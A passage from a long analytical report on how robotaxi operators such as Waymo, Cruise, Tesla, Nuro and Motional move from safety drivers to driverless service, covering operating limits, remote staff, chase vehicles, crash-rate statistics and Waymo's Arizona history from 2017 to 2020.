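Getting employees to report frankly is harder. Infobae reported that Uber has committed about $500 million to each of its two partners. With that much committed, an Uber employee who found a ride frightening may hesitate to say so a few months before the launch. Employees also know more about the technology than most customers and may forgive a pause that would alarm someone else. The company can check their reports against the vehicle's record of hard braking, long stops and calls for support. Employee-only rides still leave out passengers who are rare among staff, such as frail or very drunk people.

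An employee's consent also does not protect other road users. A pedestrian in Palo Alto has not agreed to take part in a trial, and faces the same danger whether an employee, a customer or nobody is in the back seat.

It is unclear whether employee rides in California require a passenger-service permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses vehicle testing, while the utilities commission licenses passenger service. According to EVMagz, Nuro's permits at first allowed it to carry passengers with a safety driver aboard and to test driverless vehicles without occupants, but not to carry passengers in driverless vehicles. If employees count as passengers, Nuro would have needed another permit to carry them without a safety driver.

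The law that the CPUC quotes covers the transport of passengers "for compensation", which hardly describes an employee who rides free. But a free ride is not automatically exempt, because the commission's pilot programmes also cover services that may not charge fares. Nuro seems to treat employee rides as separate from these programmes. Uber's employees were riding in the Lucid cars by 13 April, but in a letter dated 22 April Nuro (2026) was still asking the commission for an exemption to use those cars in the supervised pilot. Those rides had safety drivers, however, and Nuro's interpretation of the rules does not bind the commission. If employee rides are outside the pilots, the commission also loses some of the data that the pilots are meant to collect.

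### How a speed limit reduces injuries

Cruise's first driverless service for paying passengers had a top speed of 30 mph. A vehicle needs less distance to stop at a lower speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 87 feet ahead, and the system takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A car going 30 mph stops just before reaching the pedestrian. At 45 mph, it travels 66 feet before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 40 mph.

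A lower speed also makes any remaining collision less severe. Researchers describe this with an injury-risk curve, which they fit to records of real crashes. The usual form is:

probability of serious injury = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bv*)))

Here *v* is the impact speed, and *a* and *b* depend on who was hit and by what kind of vehicle. For illustration, suppose that a pedestrian hit at 40 mph has an even chance of serious injury, and that the odds double with every additional 5 mph:

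| Impact speed | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.5% |
| 20 mph | 6% |
| 30 mph | 20% |
| 40 mph | 50% |
| 50 mph | 80% |

The curve is steepest in the middle. Slowing from 40 to 30 mph cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, while slowing from 20 to 10 mph cuts it by less than five. On this invented curve, a 30 mph limit would keep the risk to a pedestrian at or below 20% even if the vehicle never braked.

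The speed limit applies only to the robotaxi, so it protects passengers much less if another driver runs a red light at 50 mph and hits the robotaxi from the side. A robotaxi that drives slowly on a fast road may also cause rear-end collisions, so a company with a low speed limit has to avoid fast roads.

The software makes the same mistakes at 30 mph as at 45 mph, but fewer of them end in a crash. A late reaction to a pedestrian might do no harm at 30 mph but kill someone at 45 mph. A company should therefore replay its near misses in simulation at the higher speed before it raises its speed limit.

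### Hours, roads and weather

The restrictions on three early driverless operations differ widely. Nuro's are in its test permit, as described by Electrek, and Motional's are described in reports of its launch.

| | Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022 | Nuro, Bay Area, November 2026 | Motional, Las Vegas, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Paid public rides | Tests, with employee rides to follow | Paid public rides |
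| Vehicles | Up to 30 | More than 100 delivered | Fewer than 12 |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Day or night | Noon to 10 p.m. |
| Roads | Selected streets, up to 30 mph | Two counties, up to 45 mph | No highways or airport |

Cruise's service avoided the dense downtown core, railway crossings and streets with light rail. The CPUC considered the service's overnight hours safer because there is less traffic. Fewer cars and pedestrians mean fewer chances for a collision, but people on the road at 2 a.m. are more likely to be drunk or tired and are harder to see. Operating overnight also kept Cruise from learning how its driverless cars handle school crossings, daytime deliveries and low sun.

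Motional's schedule doesn't overlap with Cruise's. It includes afternoon traffic and, in December, more than five hours of darkness, but omits the morning rush and the small hours, when people leave the casinos. Even a perfect night-time record, such as Cruise could have built, would give Motional little evidence of how its own cars would perform in the afternoon.

Engineers can enforce road limits fairly easily by removing the excluded roads from the map the vehicle uses to plan its route. Highways are often excluded because stopping in a lane is far more dangerous there than on a city street, so a minimal risk condition that works downtown may be unsafe on a highway.

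The CPUC lists heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow among the conditions in which Cruise could not operate. Because weather can change during a trip, a company enforcing such a limit has to watch the forecast, decide when to stop accepting trips, and take vehicles already in service off the road.

Waymo tracked the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026 for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. At least five vehicles got stuck on flooded streets, the city's mayor said. Before the next storm, Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m. because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A rule against driving on flooded roads is of little use if the vehicle can't recognise a flood, and Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software fault had led some of them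 to drive into standing water.

### When to widen the limits

A crash rate measured under narrow conditions doesn't automatically apply to wider ones, because it is an average over the conditions in which the fleet drove. Suppose a system crashes once per million miles at night but would crash once per 100,000 miles by day. The company couldn't learn the daytime rate from any amount of night driving. If it then opens a daytime service and drives half its miles by day, the fleet will crash about once every 182,000 miles, more than five times as often as before.

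Some of the evidence carries over from the old domain to the new one. A backup computer that takes over reliably at midnight should also do so at noon. The evidence is weaker for how the car behaves in situations that the old domain didn't contain. Waymo had years of driverless experience on city streets when California's DMV barred it from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three of its cars had entered an active freeway construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said that none of the incidents caused a collision or injury, so a count of crashes would not have included them.

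The CPUC required Cruise to submit a new safety plan and get its approval before changing the service's hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions. Cruise and several supporters wanted the commission to drop this requirement. San Francisco and three other Californian cities wanted it to cover growth beyond 30 vehicles too, but the commission did not require approval for every added vehicle. The commission admitted that it had too little data to state the net effect on safety. Companies had driven fewer than 2 million miles in its pilots, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of them, or under 20,000 miles. The commission approved the service largely because the limits kept the risk low, but this reasoning has a gap, because a fleet ten times larger would cause ten times the expected harm within the same hours and streets.

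Motional has more experience in its city, with over a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, but it would not disclose how many were driverless, CNA reported. Its chief executive, Laura Major, told Bloomberg that the company would expand first to the places with the most rider demand, according to The Straits Times. Demand is a sensible way to choose among areas where the system is ready, but it doesn't show whether the system is ready in a given area.

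A sound rule would state the evidence for each expansion before the company collects it. For a night service that wants to open by day, the rule might be:

- Change only the hours, and keep the same software, speeds and streets.
- Drive a fixed number of daytime miles with safety drivers, and stay below a maximum rate of real and simulated collisions at each level of severity.
- Start with 30 driverless vehicles by day, and count their crashes, strandings and near misses separately from those at night.
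- Return to night-only service if the daytime vehicles have three crashes serious enough for a police report within 270,000 miles.

At RAND's rates, a system as good as human drivers would break the last condition by chance in fewer than 2% of trials. A system with ten times the human crash rate would break it in 89% of trials, but one with twice the human rate would break it in only 9%. The company should therefore set a new limit each time it enlarges the fleet, because with more miles it can detect smaller differences from the human rate.

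## Observers, chase vehicles and remote staff in place of the driver

After a company removes the safety driver, it may still have someone sit in the front passenger seat with a stop button, follow in another car, or work at a screen in an office. The protection this person gives depends on what they can see, what they can control and how quickly they can act.

### Distance travelled before anyone responds

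At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres every second. If it brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, it needs another 13 metres to stop. The response times in this table are assumptions.

| Who responds | Time before the brakes act | Distance covered by then | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, or observer with a finger on the button | 1 second | 13 m | 27 m |
| Chase vehicle crew with a stop command | 2 seconds | 27 m | 40 m |
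| Remote employee who is already watching | 3 seconds | 40 m | 53 m |
| Remote employee who has to open a request first | 10 seconds | 134 m | 147 m |

In the previous section's example, a pedestrian stepped into the road 87 feet (about 27 metres) ahead. Someone who brakes the car after one second stops it just in time. If they take two seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at almost full speed, because it has covered the 27 metres before it starts to slow. One extra second removes nearly all the protection against a sudden hazard. The delay matters much less when the danger develops slowly, such as when a car is waiting at the edge of a flooded street.

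### A stop button in the passenger seat

A passenger-seat observer sees almost the same road as a safety driver and can react about as fast, but has fewer controls. When Cruise began testing with an empty driver's seat in 2020, its observer had a "kill switch" but no access to the driving controls, according to Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco*. Tesla's observers in Austin, whom the company calls safety monitors, also had a kill switch, Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reported.

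A stop button helps when the car has failed to detect something ahead, such as a parked truck. It doesn't help much if the car has drifted into the oncoming lane, because stopping leaves it in the path of other traffic. It is useless when the safest response is to speed up or swerve.

Pressing the stop button can also cause a crash. If a car is following 15 metres behind at 30 mph, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the robotaxi, it will hit the robotaxi because it needs a gap of at least 20 metres. A safety driver who is unsure about a hazard can slow gently or steer towards the kerb, while an observer can only stop the vehicle completely or do nothing. A second button for pulling over would be safer in many of these cases, but too slow for a pedestrian directly ahead.

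Miles with an observer therefore fall between supervised and driverless miles. In the first section's example, the fleet crashes once every 5 million miles with safety drivers and once every 100,000 miles without them. If observers prevented 70% of the crashes that happen without safety drivers, the fleet would crash about once every 333,000 miles. A company that counted miles with observers as driverless would make its system look more than three times as safe as it is without them.

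### What a chase vehicle is for

The crew of a chase vehicle can monitor the driverless car, recover it when it gets stuck, and shield it from traffic behind. Monitoring prevents a crash only if the crew can also stop the car, as TuSimple's crew could in Arizona. Even then, the car may block the crew's view of a pedestrian in front of it. The crew is more useful for problems that develop more slowly, such as a car that keeps straddling two lanes.

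A recovery crew arrives only after the car has failed. In Chandler, a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger failed to navigate traffic cones and blocked a lane, then drove off just before a support crew reached it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. Waymo told the passenger that a remote specialist had given the car "incorrect guidance". A recovery crew needs a reliable way to keep the car still before anyone walks up to it.

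A chase vehicle close behind a driverless car reduces the danger of a sudden stop, because traffic from behind reaches a human-driven car first. It also distorts the crash record. Most of the actual contacts in Waymo's Phoenix data were rear-end collisions. If a chase vehicle had been close behind, many of the drivers who hit the Waymo would have hit the chase vehicle instead or kept further back. An operator that removes its chase vehicles should therefore expect more rear-end collisions, even if its software is no worse.

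### Remote monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote staff can do three different jobs: remote assistance, remote driving, and remote monitoring, in which they watch vehicles without waiting for a request.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what their remote staff do. Aurora replied that its staff can only advise its trucks, and that if a truck gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Waymo's staff don't continuously watch any vehicle, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). They have a tool that can move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, but Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla was the only company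 whose staff could take over the driving.

The replies also covered latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, collects the figures. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m, at worst 6.7 m |
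| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
| Zoox | at worst 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | |

Markey's office regards Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines as a safety risk, partly because of the longer delay. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. But Waymo says its staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request, and in three seconds the car travels 40 metres. Remote assistance therefore can't prevent a sudden collision, wherever the staff are, and Waymo says it isn't meant to. Delay matters far more in remote driving, where the person has to react to a picture that is already out of date. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can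 make remote driving dangerous, and found no study or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

Bad advice is a more serious problem. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote employee gave the vehicle incorrect information, although all seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A remote assistant can prevent a mistake when the car stops and requests help before it acts, and can get a stuck car moving again. But the assistant can also introduce mistakes, which the software has to catch.

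### How often the vehicles ask for help

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles send requests for remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but told Markey that requests per mile had fallen and that its system resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Motional disclosed only what the requests are about. The share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. This suggests that its software has become better at getting round such obstacles, but its requests per mile could still have risen.

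Cruise had been more open. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that remote staff assisted its vehicles 2% to 4% of the time. At 4%, an assistant who was never idle could serve 25 vehicles.

Waymo has disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to the website HumanProgress, Chinese regulators long required about one for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. HumanProgress concludes from Waymo's ratio that the company's system handles the vast majority of situations without remote help.

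Waymo has too few remote staff per car for them to be driving the cars, but that doesn't show that requests for help are rare. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet drives about 4 million miles. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or about one every three miles, though the true rate may be far lower.

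An average ratio also doesn't show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and 5% of the 3,000 vehicles asked for help, 70 people would face 150 requests. If each request took five minutes, the last ten vehicles would wait ten minutes, possibly in a traffic lane.

### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla's service in Austin has involved all three kinds of substitute.

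| Date | What changed in Austin | What Tesla disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Rides began with a monitor in the front passenger seat | The launch |
| December 2025 | Tests began with nobody aboard | Elon Musk confirmed the tests |
| 22 January 2026 | First public rides without a monitor aboard | The rides, and that only "a few" cars were involved |
| 3 June 2026 | Rides without monitors extended across the metropolitan area | The area, but no fleet size |
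| August 2026 | A tracker found no monitors on any logged ride | No announcement |

The exact launch date and the June expansion come from Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year*, a vendor's blog post. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) supports the December and January dates. According to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote in January that the share of cars without monitors would grow.

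SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* reports that Musk announced drives with "no safety monitor in the car" and that Tesla's own account called them "full unsupervised". On the same day, Tesla enthusiast Joe Tegtmeyer posted a video of his ride in which two black Teslas followed the robotaxi, according to Landymore's *There's Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*. Tegtmeyer guessed that they were there for "validation".

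Hurd (2026) concluded in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* that Tesla had moved its monitors into the chase cars. That is plausible, but the video doesn't show whether the people in those cars could stop the robotaxi, and a few rides can't establish that every robotaxi had an escort. A week later, Tesla had not explained the cars' purpose. If the people in the chase cars could intervene, those rides were not driverless under the strict definition. If they could only watch or recover the robotaxi, it was driving without their protection, and the escort mainly collected data.

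The August report came from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies mostly on riders to log their own trips. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* says the site recorded 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. The rides were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95% upper limit on the share of rides with a monitor would be about 1.8%. The site's creator, Ethan McKanna, had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. But Bonk noted that riders on social media gave similar accounts, so the change was probably real. Its size is less certain, because McKanna had just added sources that revealed more unsupervised cars.

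A tracker can show that the front seats are empty, but not what remote staff are doing. In August a passenger filmed an Austin robotaxi as it crept forward, reversed and drove through a line of plastic posts. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the software did this on its own or a remote employee had approved it.

In a reply to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla described remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph a car covers 4.5 metres a second, so it would travel about 6 metres before braking, given a one-second operator reaction time and an assumed 0.4 seconds of total delay.

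By October 2026 five of Tesla's 36 federal robotaxi crash reports involved a remote driver, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In July 2025 a car drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third hit a tree stump in Houston, and the other two crashes were bumps at about 1 mph or less. The speed limit kept the crashes minor. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over, so outsiders can't calculate how risky takeovers are.

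A monitor was aboard in both the fence and barricade crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel, although Tesla's Austin monitors normally sat in the passenger seat. Wherever the monitor sat, having one person in the car and another working remotely didn't prevent the crashes. Each may have assumed that the other was in charge, but the published accounts don't explain why the monitor didn't stop the car.

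### Using these miles to remove the substitute

Data from monitored rides can help justify removing the monitor if the company records every intervention and estimates what would have happened without it, as Waymo did for its safety drivers' takeovers. Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 miles with passenger-seat observers and has one crash serious enough for a police report. That is 2 crashes per million miles, close to the human rate of 1.9 in RAND's 2016 study. The observers also pressed the button 40 times, and in simulations without their intervention, three of those events ended in similar crashes. The estimated rate without observers is 8 per million miles, four times as high, with a 95% upper limit of about 18.

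Tesla has not published the number of times its monitors intervened, so outsiders can't make this calculation for Austin. The mileage since the monitors left helps only a little. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles across all its cities in late July 2026, and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Human drivers would average about 0.7 reported crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have none about half the time. Tesla also gathered these miles after it decided to start removing the monitors in January.

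Monitored rides also leave some of the car's abilities untested, such as recognising when it needs help. Before the fence crash, the monitor asked for remote help because the car wouldn't move, according to Electrek (2026), and before the barricade crash the monitor asked for help with navigation. With nobody in the front seats, the system has to recognise the problem itself, or a passenger has to ask for help. A company could test this while monitors are still aboard by telling them to wait before asking, unless there is danger, and recording whether the car asks for help itself.

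Removing one substitute at a time makes the results easier to interpret. If a company removes the observer and the chase vehicle in the same week and crashes increase, it can't easily tell whether the cars are making errors that the observer used to stop or are more exposed to traffic from behind.

Remote assistance is different because companies intend to keep it. Miles driven with remote assistance are fair evidence for a service that has the same help, as long as the staff remain as skilled and answer as quickly. If a fleet triples in size with the same number of assistants, it no longer meets that condition. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more staff or reduces the number of available robotaxis.

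## Waymo in Arizona, 2017 to 2020

Waymo first took safety drivers out of some of its Arizona minivans in October 2017 and, according to press reports, put them back about a year later. It tried again in 2019 and opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020.

| Date | Driver's seat | Who rode | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Empty | An employee in the back | A small part of Chandler |
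| March 2018 | Empty on some trips | Volunteers from the public | Phoenix suburbs |
| Autumn 2018 | Safety driver | Volunteers and staff | About 60 square miles |
| December 2018 | Safety driver | Paying customers, all former volunteers | About 100 square miles |
| From summer 2019 | Empty on some trips | Selected customers | Slightly larger than San Francisco |
| October 2020 | Empty | The public | About 50 square miles |

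### The announcement of November 2017

Krisher (2017), in *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers*, dates the first run, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, to 19 October. Waymo announced it on 7 November, when its chief executive, John Krafcik, spoke at a conference in Lisbon. He said it "wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo", according to Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*. Members of the public would ride in the vans within a few months.

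The employee in the back seat couldn't steer but, like any passenger, could press a button to stop the van. Waymo's safety report from that year describes a "Pull Over" button that makes the van stop at the nearest safe place. If the employee had only this button, they could end a trip but could hardly prevent a collision. They would have provided less protection than Cruise's and Tesla's later observers, who had kill switches, and the runs would have been close to driverless under the strict definition.

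Fox Business' *Waymo's Self-Driving Milepost* reports that Waymo would say only that more than one van took part. Korosec put the number at about 100, but Krisher gave that figure for Waymo's whole Phoenix fleet. In its announcement, Waymo mentioned only "a subset of our fleet".

Waymo had also prepared the publicity. *Look, Ma, No Anything Whatsoever* (Bigelow, 2017) describes seven months of groundwork for the operation and a month of marketing before the announcement. In late October, when the first vans were already driving in Chandler, the company invited several dozen reporters to its test track in California. A company would promote such a step whether or not its evidence was good, so the campaign alone doesn't show that Waymo's was.

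### The evidence public in 2017

Shortly before the announcement, Waymo published its first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*. It explains how the sensors, software and backup systems work and how engineers test them. Its figures for testing are all quantities:

- 3.5 million miles on public roads in more than 20 cities
- 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016, and up to 8 million a day by 2017
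- more than 20,000 scenarios staged on a closed track for use in the simulator
- 28 driving skills that the US Department of Transportation recommended testing, and 19 examples of skills that Waymo added.

The report gives no crash rate, disengagement rate or share of tests passed, and no threshold that the vans had to meet before Waymo removed the driver. Its list therefore does not show how well the vans performed.

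One finding in the report does bear on the decision to remove the safety driver. In 2012 Waymo, then a Google project, tested a system that drove on the freeway but needed a person ready to take over at any moment. The people in the driver's seat trusted it too much and stopped watching the road properly. Waymo cites this as a reason to build a system that never needs a human driver. The finding is a good argument against relying on people who stop paying attention, but it doesn't show that the 2017 software could drive safely without an attentive safety driver.

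Fox Business reported that only one crash in 3.5 million miles had been blamed on Waymo's driving, when one of its cars hit the side of a bus at 2 mph in California in 2016. At the rate in RAND's 2016 study, human drivers would have about seven reported crashes over that distance, but the two figures aren't comparable because the human rate includes crashes that other people caused and Waymo's cars had safety drivers aboard.

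A more relevant number circulated among enthusiasts. The blog post *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* reported that Waymo had gone 83,000 miles between "necessary interventions", meaning takeovers without which the car would have hit something. When a reader asked for the source, the author said the figure was a couple of years old and was Waymo's longest distance without such a takeover. A record distance is longer than the average, so the figure made the system look safer than it was.

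The same author guessed that by 2017 Waymo's vehicles could drive more than 500,000 miles between minor bumps. The simulations of Waymo's 2019 driving predicted one contact every 133,000 miles without safety drivers, far more often than he had guessed, even after two more years of development. The comparison is rough because the simulations counted some very light contacts that he may not have had in mind.

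He had inferred the safety record partly from the decision, reasoning that Waymo would not remove the driver unless its internal results were very strong. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, was more careful, telling Krisher that the tests showed Waymo's confidence in the vehicles, "at least in this environment", and that Waymo knew its system wasn't ready for bad weather. But Krafcik was confident that the system could handle every situation on public roads without a human.

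### A deadline and a difficult summer

On 13 March 2018 Krafcik showed a video of volunteers from the early rider programme riding with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo had offered supervised rides through the programme since April 2017. *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018) described the driverless part of the programme as small. Waymo had therefore kept its promise to offer public driverless rides within a few months, at least to a few people.

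About a week later, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in the Phoenix area. Uber's safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. On 27 March, the New York Times reported that Waymo expected to start its ride service by the end of the year and intended to move quickly to driverless rides. Krafcik remained publicly confident that the vehicles could operate safely in virtually any situation, according to the extract in Phoenix New Times' *Drivers Needed* (2018).

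The public record gave less reason for confidence. Waymo's safety drivers took over once every 5,600 miles in California in 2017. Arizona did not require companies to report takeovers, so there was no equivalent public figure for the city where Waymo planned to launch. Waymo pointed out that not every takeover prevented something dangerous.

In August The Information, a technology news site, reported that the vans had trouble crossing the T-junction nearest to Waymo's base in Chandler. A woman who worked nearby said she had nearly hit one that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Smart Cities Dive's summary of the report said that safety drivers often had to take control. Waymo asked for patience and repeated that it would launch that year. Later that month, *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (Robohub, 2018) described operation without a safety driver as "still very rare, and on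 limited streets".

Reporters from the Arizona Republic then followed Waymo vans for 170 miles in October, with safety drivers at the wheel. The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* summarises what they saw. The vans repeatedly signalled lane changes without completing them, and one change took 83 seconds. A van with a green light also stopped before a junction and avoided a car that had run the red. Waymo would not tell the reporters whether the software or the safety driver had braked, so the near miss could count as evidence for or against removing the driver.

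Most of this behaviour was hesitant rather than aggressive. A defender of Waymo could see that as a good sign, although sudden stops also cause crashes.

### The drivers return

In November 2018, The Information reported that Waymo had put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced vans within the past month or so because of safety concerns. For about a year before that, the drivers had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back. The vans drove in an area of about 60 square miles.

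Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018) adds that in the rest of its fleet, Waymo put a second employee in the vans on day shifts as well as night shifts and installed cameras to detect tired drivers. In June a safety driver had apparently fallen asleep, switched off the driving software by accident and crashed.

That crash was a failure of the safety driver, so it explains the cameras and the second employee better than it explains the return of drivers to vans that had been operating without them. Waymo may have found a fault in the software, moved the vans to harder streets or decided after Herzberg's death to accept less risk. If the reason was a new fault or harder streets, the 2017 decision to remove the drivers could still have been sound. A stricter standard would suggest that Waymo had originally accepted more risk than it later thought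 reasonable. The published accounts rely on unnamed sources and don't establish which explanation is right.

### A launch with drivers

Waymo opened its commercial service, Waymo One, on 5 December 2018 (Waymo, 2018). It was available at first to about 400 people from the early rider programme, and rides cost about as much as those on Uber or Lyft. Every van had a safety driver at launch, according to The Drive's *Waymo Finally Launches Its Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service* (2018).

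Waymo kept its promise to launch a commercial service before the end of the year, but Phoenix New Times judged that it had failed because Krafcik had led people to expect driverless vehicles. Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), by a former member of Google's team, called the launch "quite a step down" from what people had anticipated, "though for sensible reasons".

Waymo played down safety when it explained to Phoenix New Times why it was keeping the drivers. It said a key reason was comfort and convenience, since the vans could still take too long to merge or slow down for no valid reason. This seems to conflict with The Information's report of safety concerns a few weeks earlier, although both could be true. Waymo also expected to take a long time to offer a fully driverless ride service. It planned to continue limited driverless tests in the meantime, so drivers may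 not have returned to every van.

By then the fleet had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Launches Nation's First Commercial Self-Driving Taxi in Arizona*. That was almost three times its total in late 2017, but a safety driver was aboard for nearly all the new miles.

### From selected riders to the public

Waymo began carrying selected customers without safety drivers in the summer of 2019. That October it emailed customers that "completely driverless" cars were on the way, and a spokesperson confirmed to Phoenix New Times that some early riders were already taking such trips. According to a commentary on the website of AMPO, an association of American transport planners, Waymo ran limited driverless trips in 2018 and far more in autumn 2019, with no attendant in the car.

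These riders had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the public learned little from their trips. An Axios reporter rode in a driverless van in early 2020 and found it awe-inspiring, but Axios' *Waymo's driverless milestone marks the start of AV race* (2020) concluded that the milestone was only a beginning for Waymo.

On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to existing Waymo One customers and planned to add new ones over the next few weeks. Riders could bring friends and talk about their rides. The service covered about 50 square miles, according to SFist's *Waymo unleashes fully driverless taxis in Phoenix only* (2020). That was half the area of the supervised service of 2018. SFist remarked that the only proof so far that the service worked was Waymo's promotional tweet. Waymo published its crash study later that month.

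The pandemic may have influenced the timing. Waymo announced that it planned to make all rides driverless in the near term and to bring back rides with safety drivers once it had fitted barriers between the front and rear seats. Removing the driver removed the risk of infection between driver and passenger. Waymo doesn't give this as a reason for opening the service, but it made driverless rides more attractive at the time, regardless of the safety evidence.

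### How small the early programme was

Waymo had recorded 74,000 driverless miles by September 2020, including 65,000 in the Phoenix area after 1 January 2019. The other 9,000 or so came before 2019.

| Period | Driverless miles | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to December 2018 | About 9,000 | About 600 |
| January 2019 to September 2020 | 65,000 | About 3,100 |

The 9,000-mile total is approximate and may include miles from outside Arizona, because it covers all of Waymo's driving. It may also include trips with an employee in the passenger or back seat, since Waymo's definition of driverless operation would allow this if the employee was not expected to do any of the driving.

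Even so, the 9,000-mile figure makes some of the early reporting implausible. If 100 vans had shared those miles, each would have driven 90 miles in more than 14 months. Either far fewer vans took part or they rarely drove without someone at the wheel. Over the same period, Waymo's supervised fleet drove about 6.5 million miles, roughly 700 times as many.

The first attempt therefore exposed the public to little risk, but Waymo also learned little from it about crash rates. Human drivers would have about 0.02 reported crashes in 9,000 miles. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have an 84% chance of having none. At California's 2017 disengagement rate, a safety driver would have taken over only once or twice.

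The opening in October 2020 was a much larger step. At the start of that year, 5% to 10% of Waymo's 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides were driverless. If Waymo returned to the same number of rides and all were driverless, it would give 10 to 20 times as many driverless rides as before. Assuming 5 miles per ride, the service would match the driverless mileage of the previous three years within two to four months.

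### Ahead of the evidence, or cautious?

On one reading, Waymo announced driverless cars before it had the evidence for them. Krafcik declared in 2017 that they had arrived, but the only figures Waymo offered were amounts of testing. In March 2018 he promised a rapid move to driverless rides, and by the end of the year the safety drivers were back. A system ready for virtually any situation should not have needed them. Rivals may have added to the pressure on Waymo, since Abuelsamid expected General Motors' Cruise to be the next company to test without drivers.

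The other reading is that Waymo was cautious and let a deadline pass. It drove very few miles without drivers, kept employees in many of the vans and put the drivers back even though this embarrassed the company just before its launch. It also hired Deborah Hersman, a former head of the federal accident investigation board, as its chief safety officer. Krafcik told a conference in November 2018 that "we're going to take our time". The public could not ride without a driver until almost two years later.

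The first reading fits what Waymo told the public, and the second fits how it operated the vans. Waymo seems to have opened the service in December 2018 to meet its deadline, but with safety drivers because it had doubts about the vans. This was a lesser service than Waymo had promised, but launching it was safer than launching the promised one on time.

Some evidence suggests that the system had improved by 2020. Waymo's California disengagement rate fell from one every 5,600 miles in 2017 to about one every 30,000 in 2020, although a company can lower this rate without improving its software. The driverless vans had also been in only one collision since the start of 2019. This was better evidence than Waymo had offered in 2017, but the mileage was still so small that the decision to open rested mainly on simulations and internal reviews.

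Waymo has not published the results of its reviews from October 2017 or autumn 2018. If the results showed that the vans met a fixed limit in 2017 and failed it a year later, that would be strong evidence that Waymo used safety data to decide when to remove the drivers and when to bring them back. If Waymo had no such limit in 2017, the first removal depended on its executives' confidence in the system, and bringing the drivers back corrected a premature decision.

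## Cruise in San Francisco, 2020 to 2023

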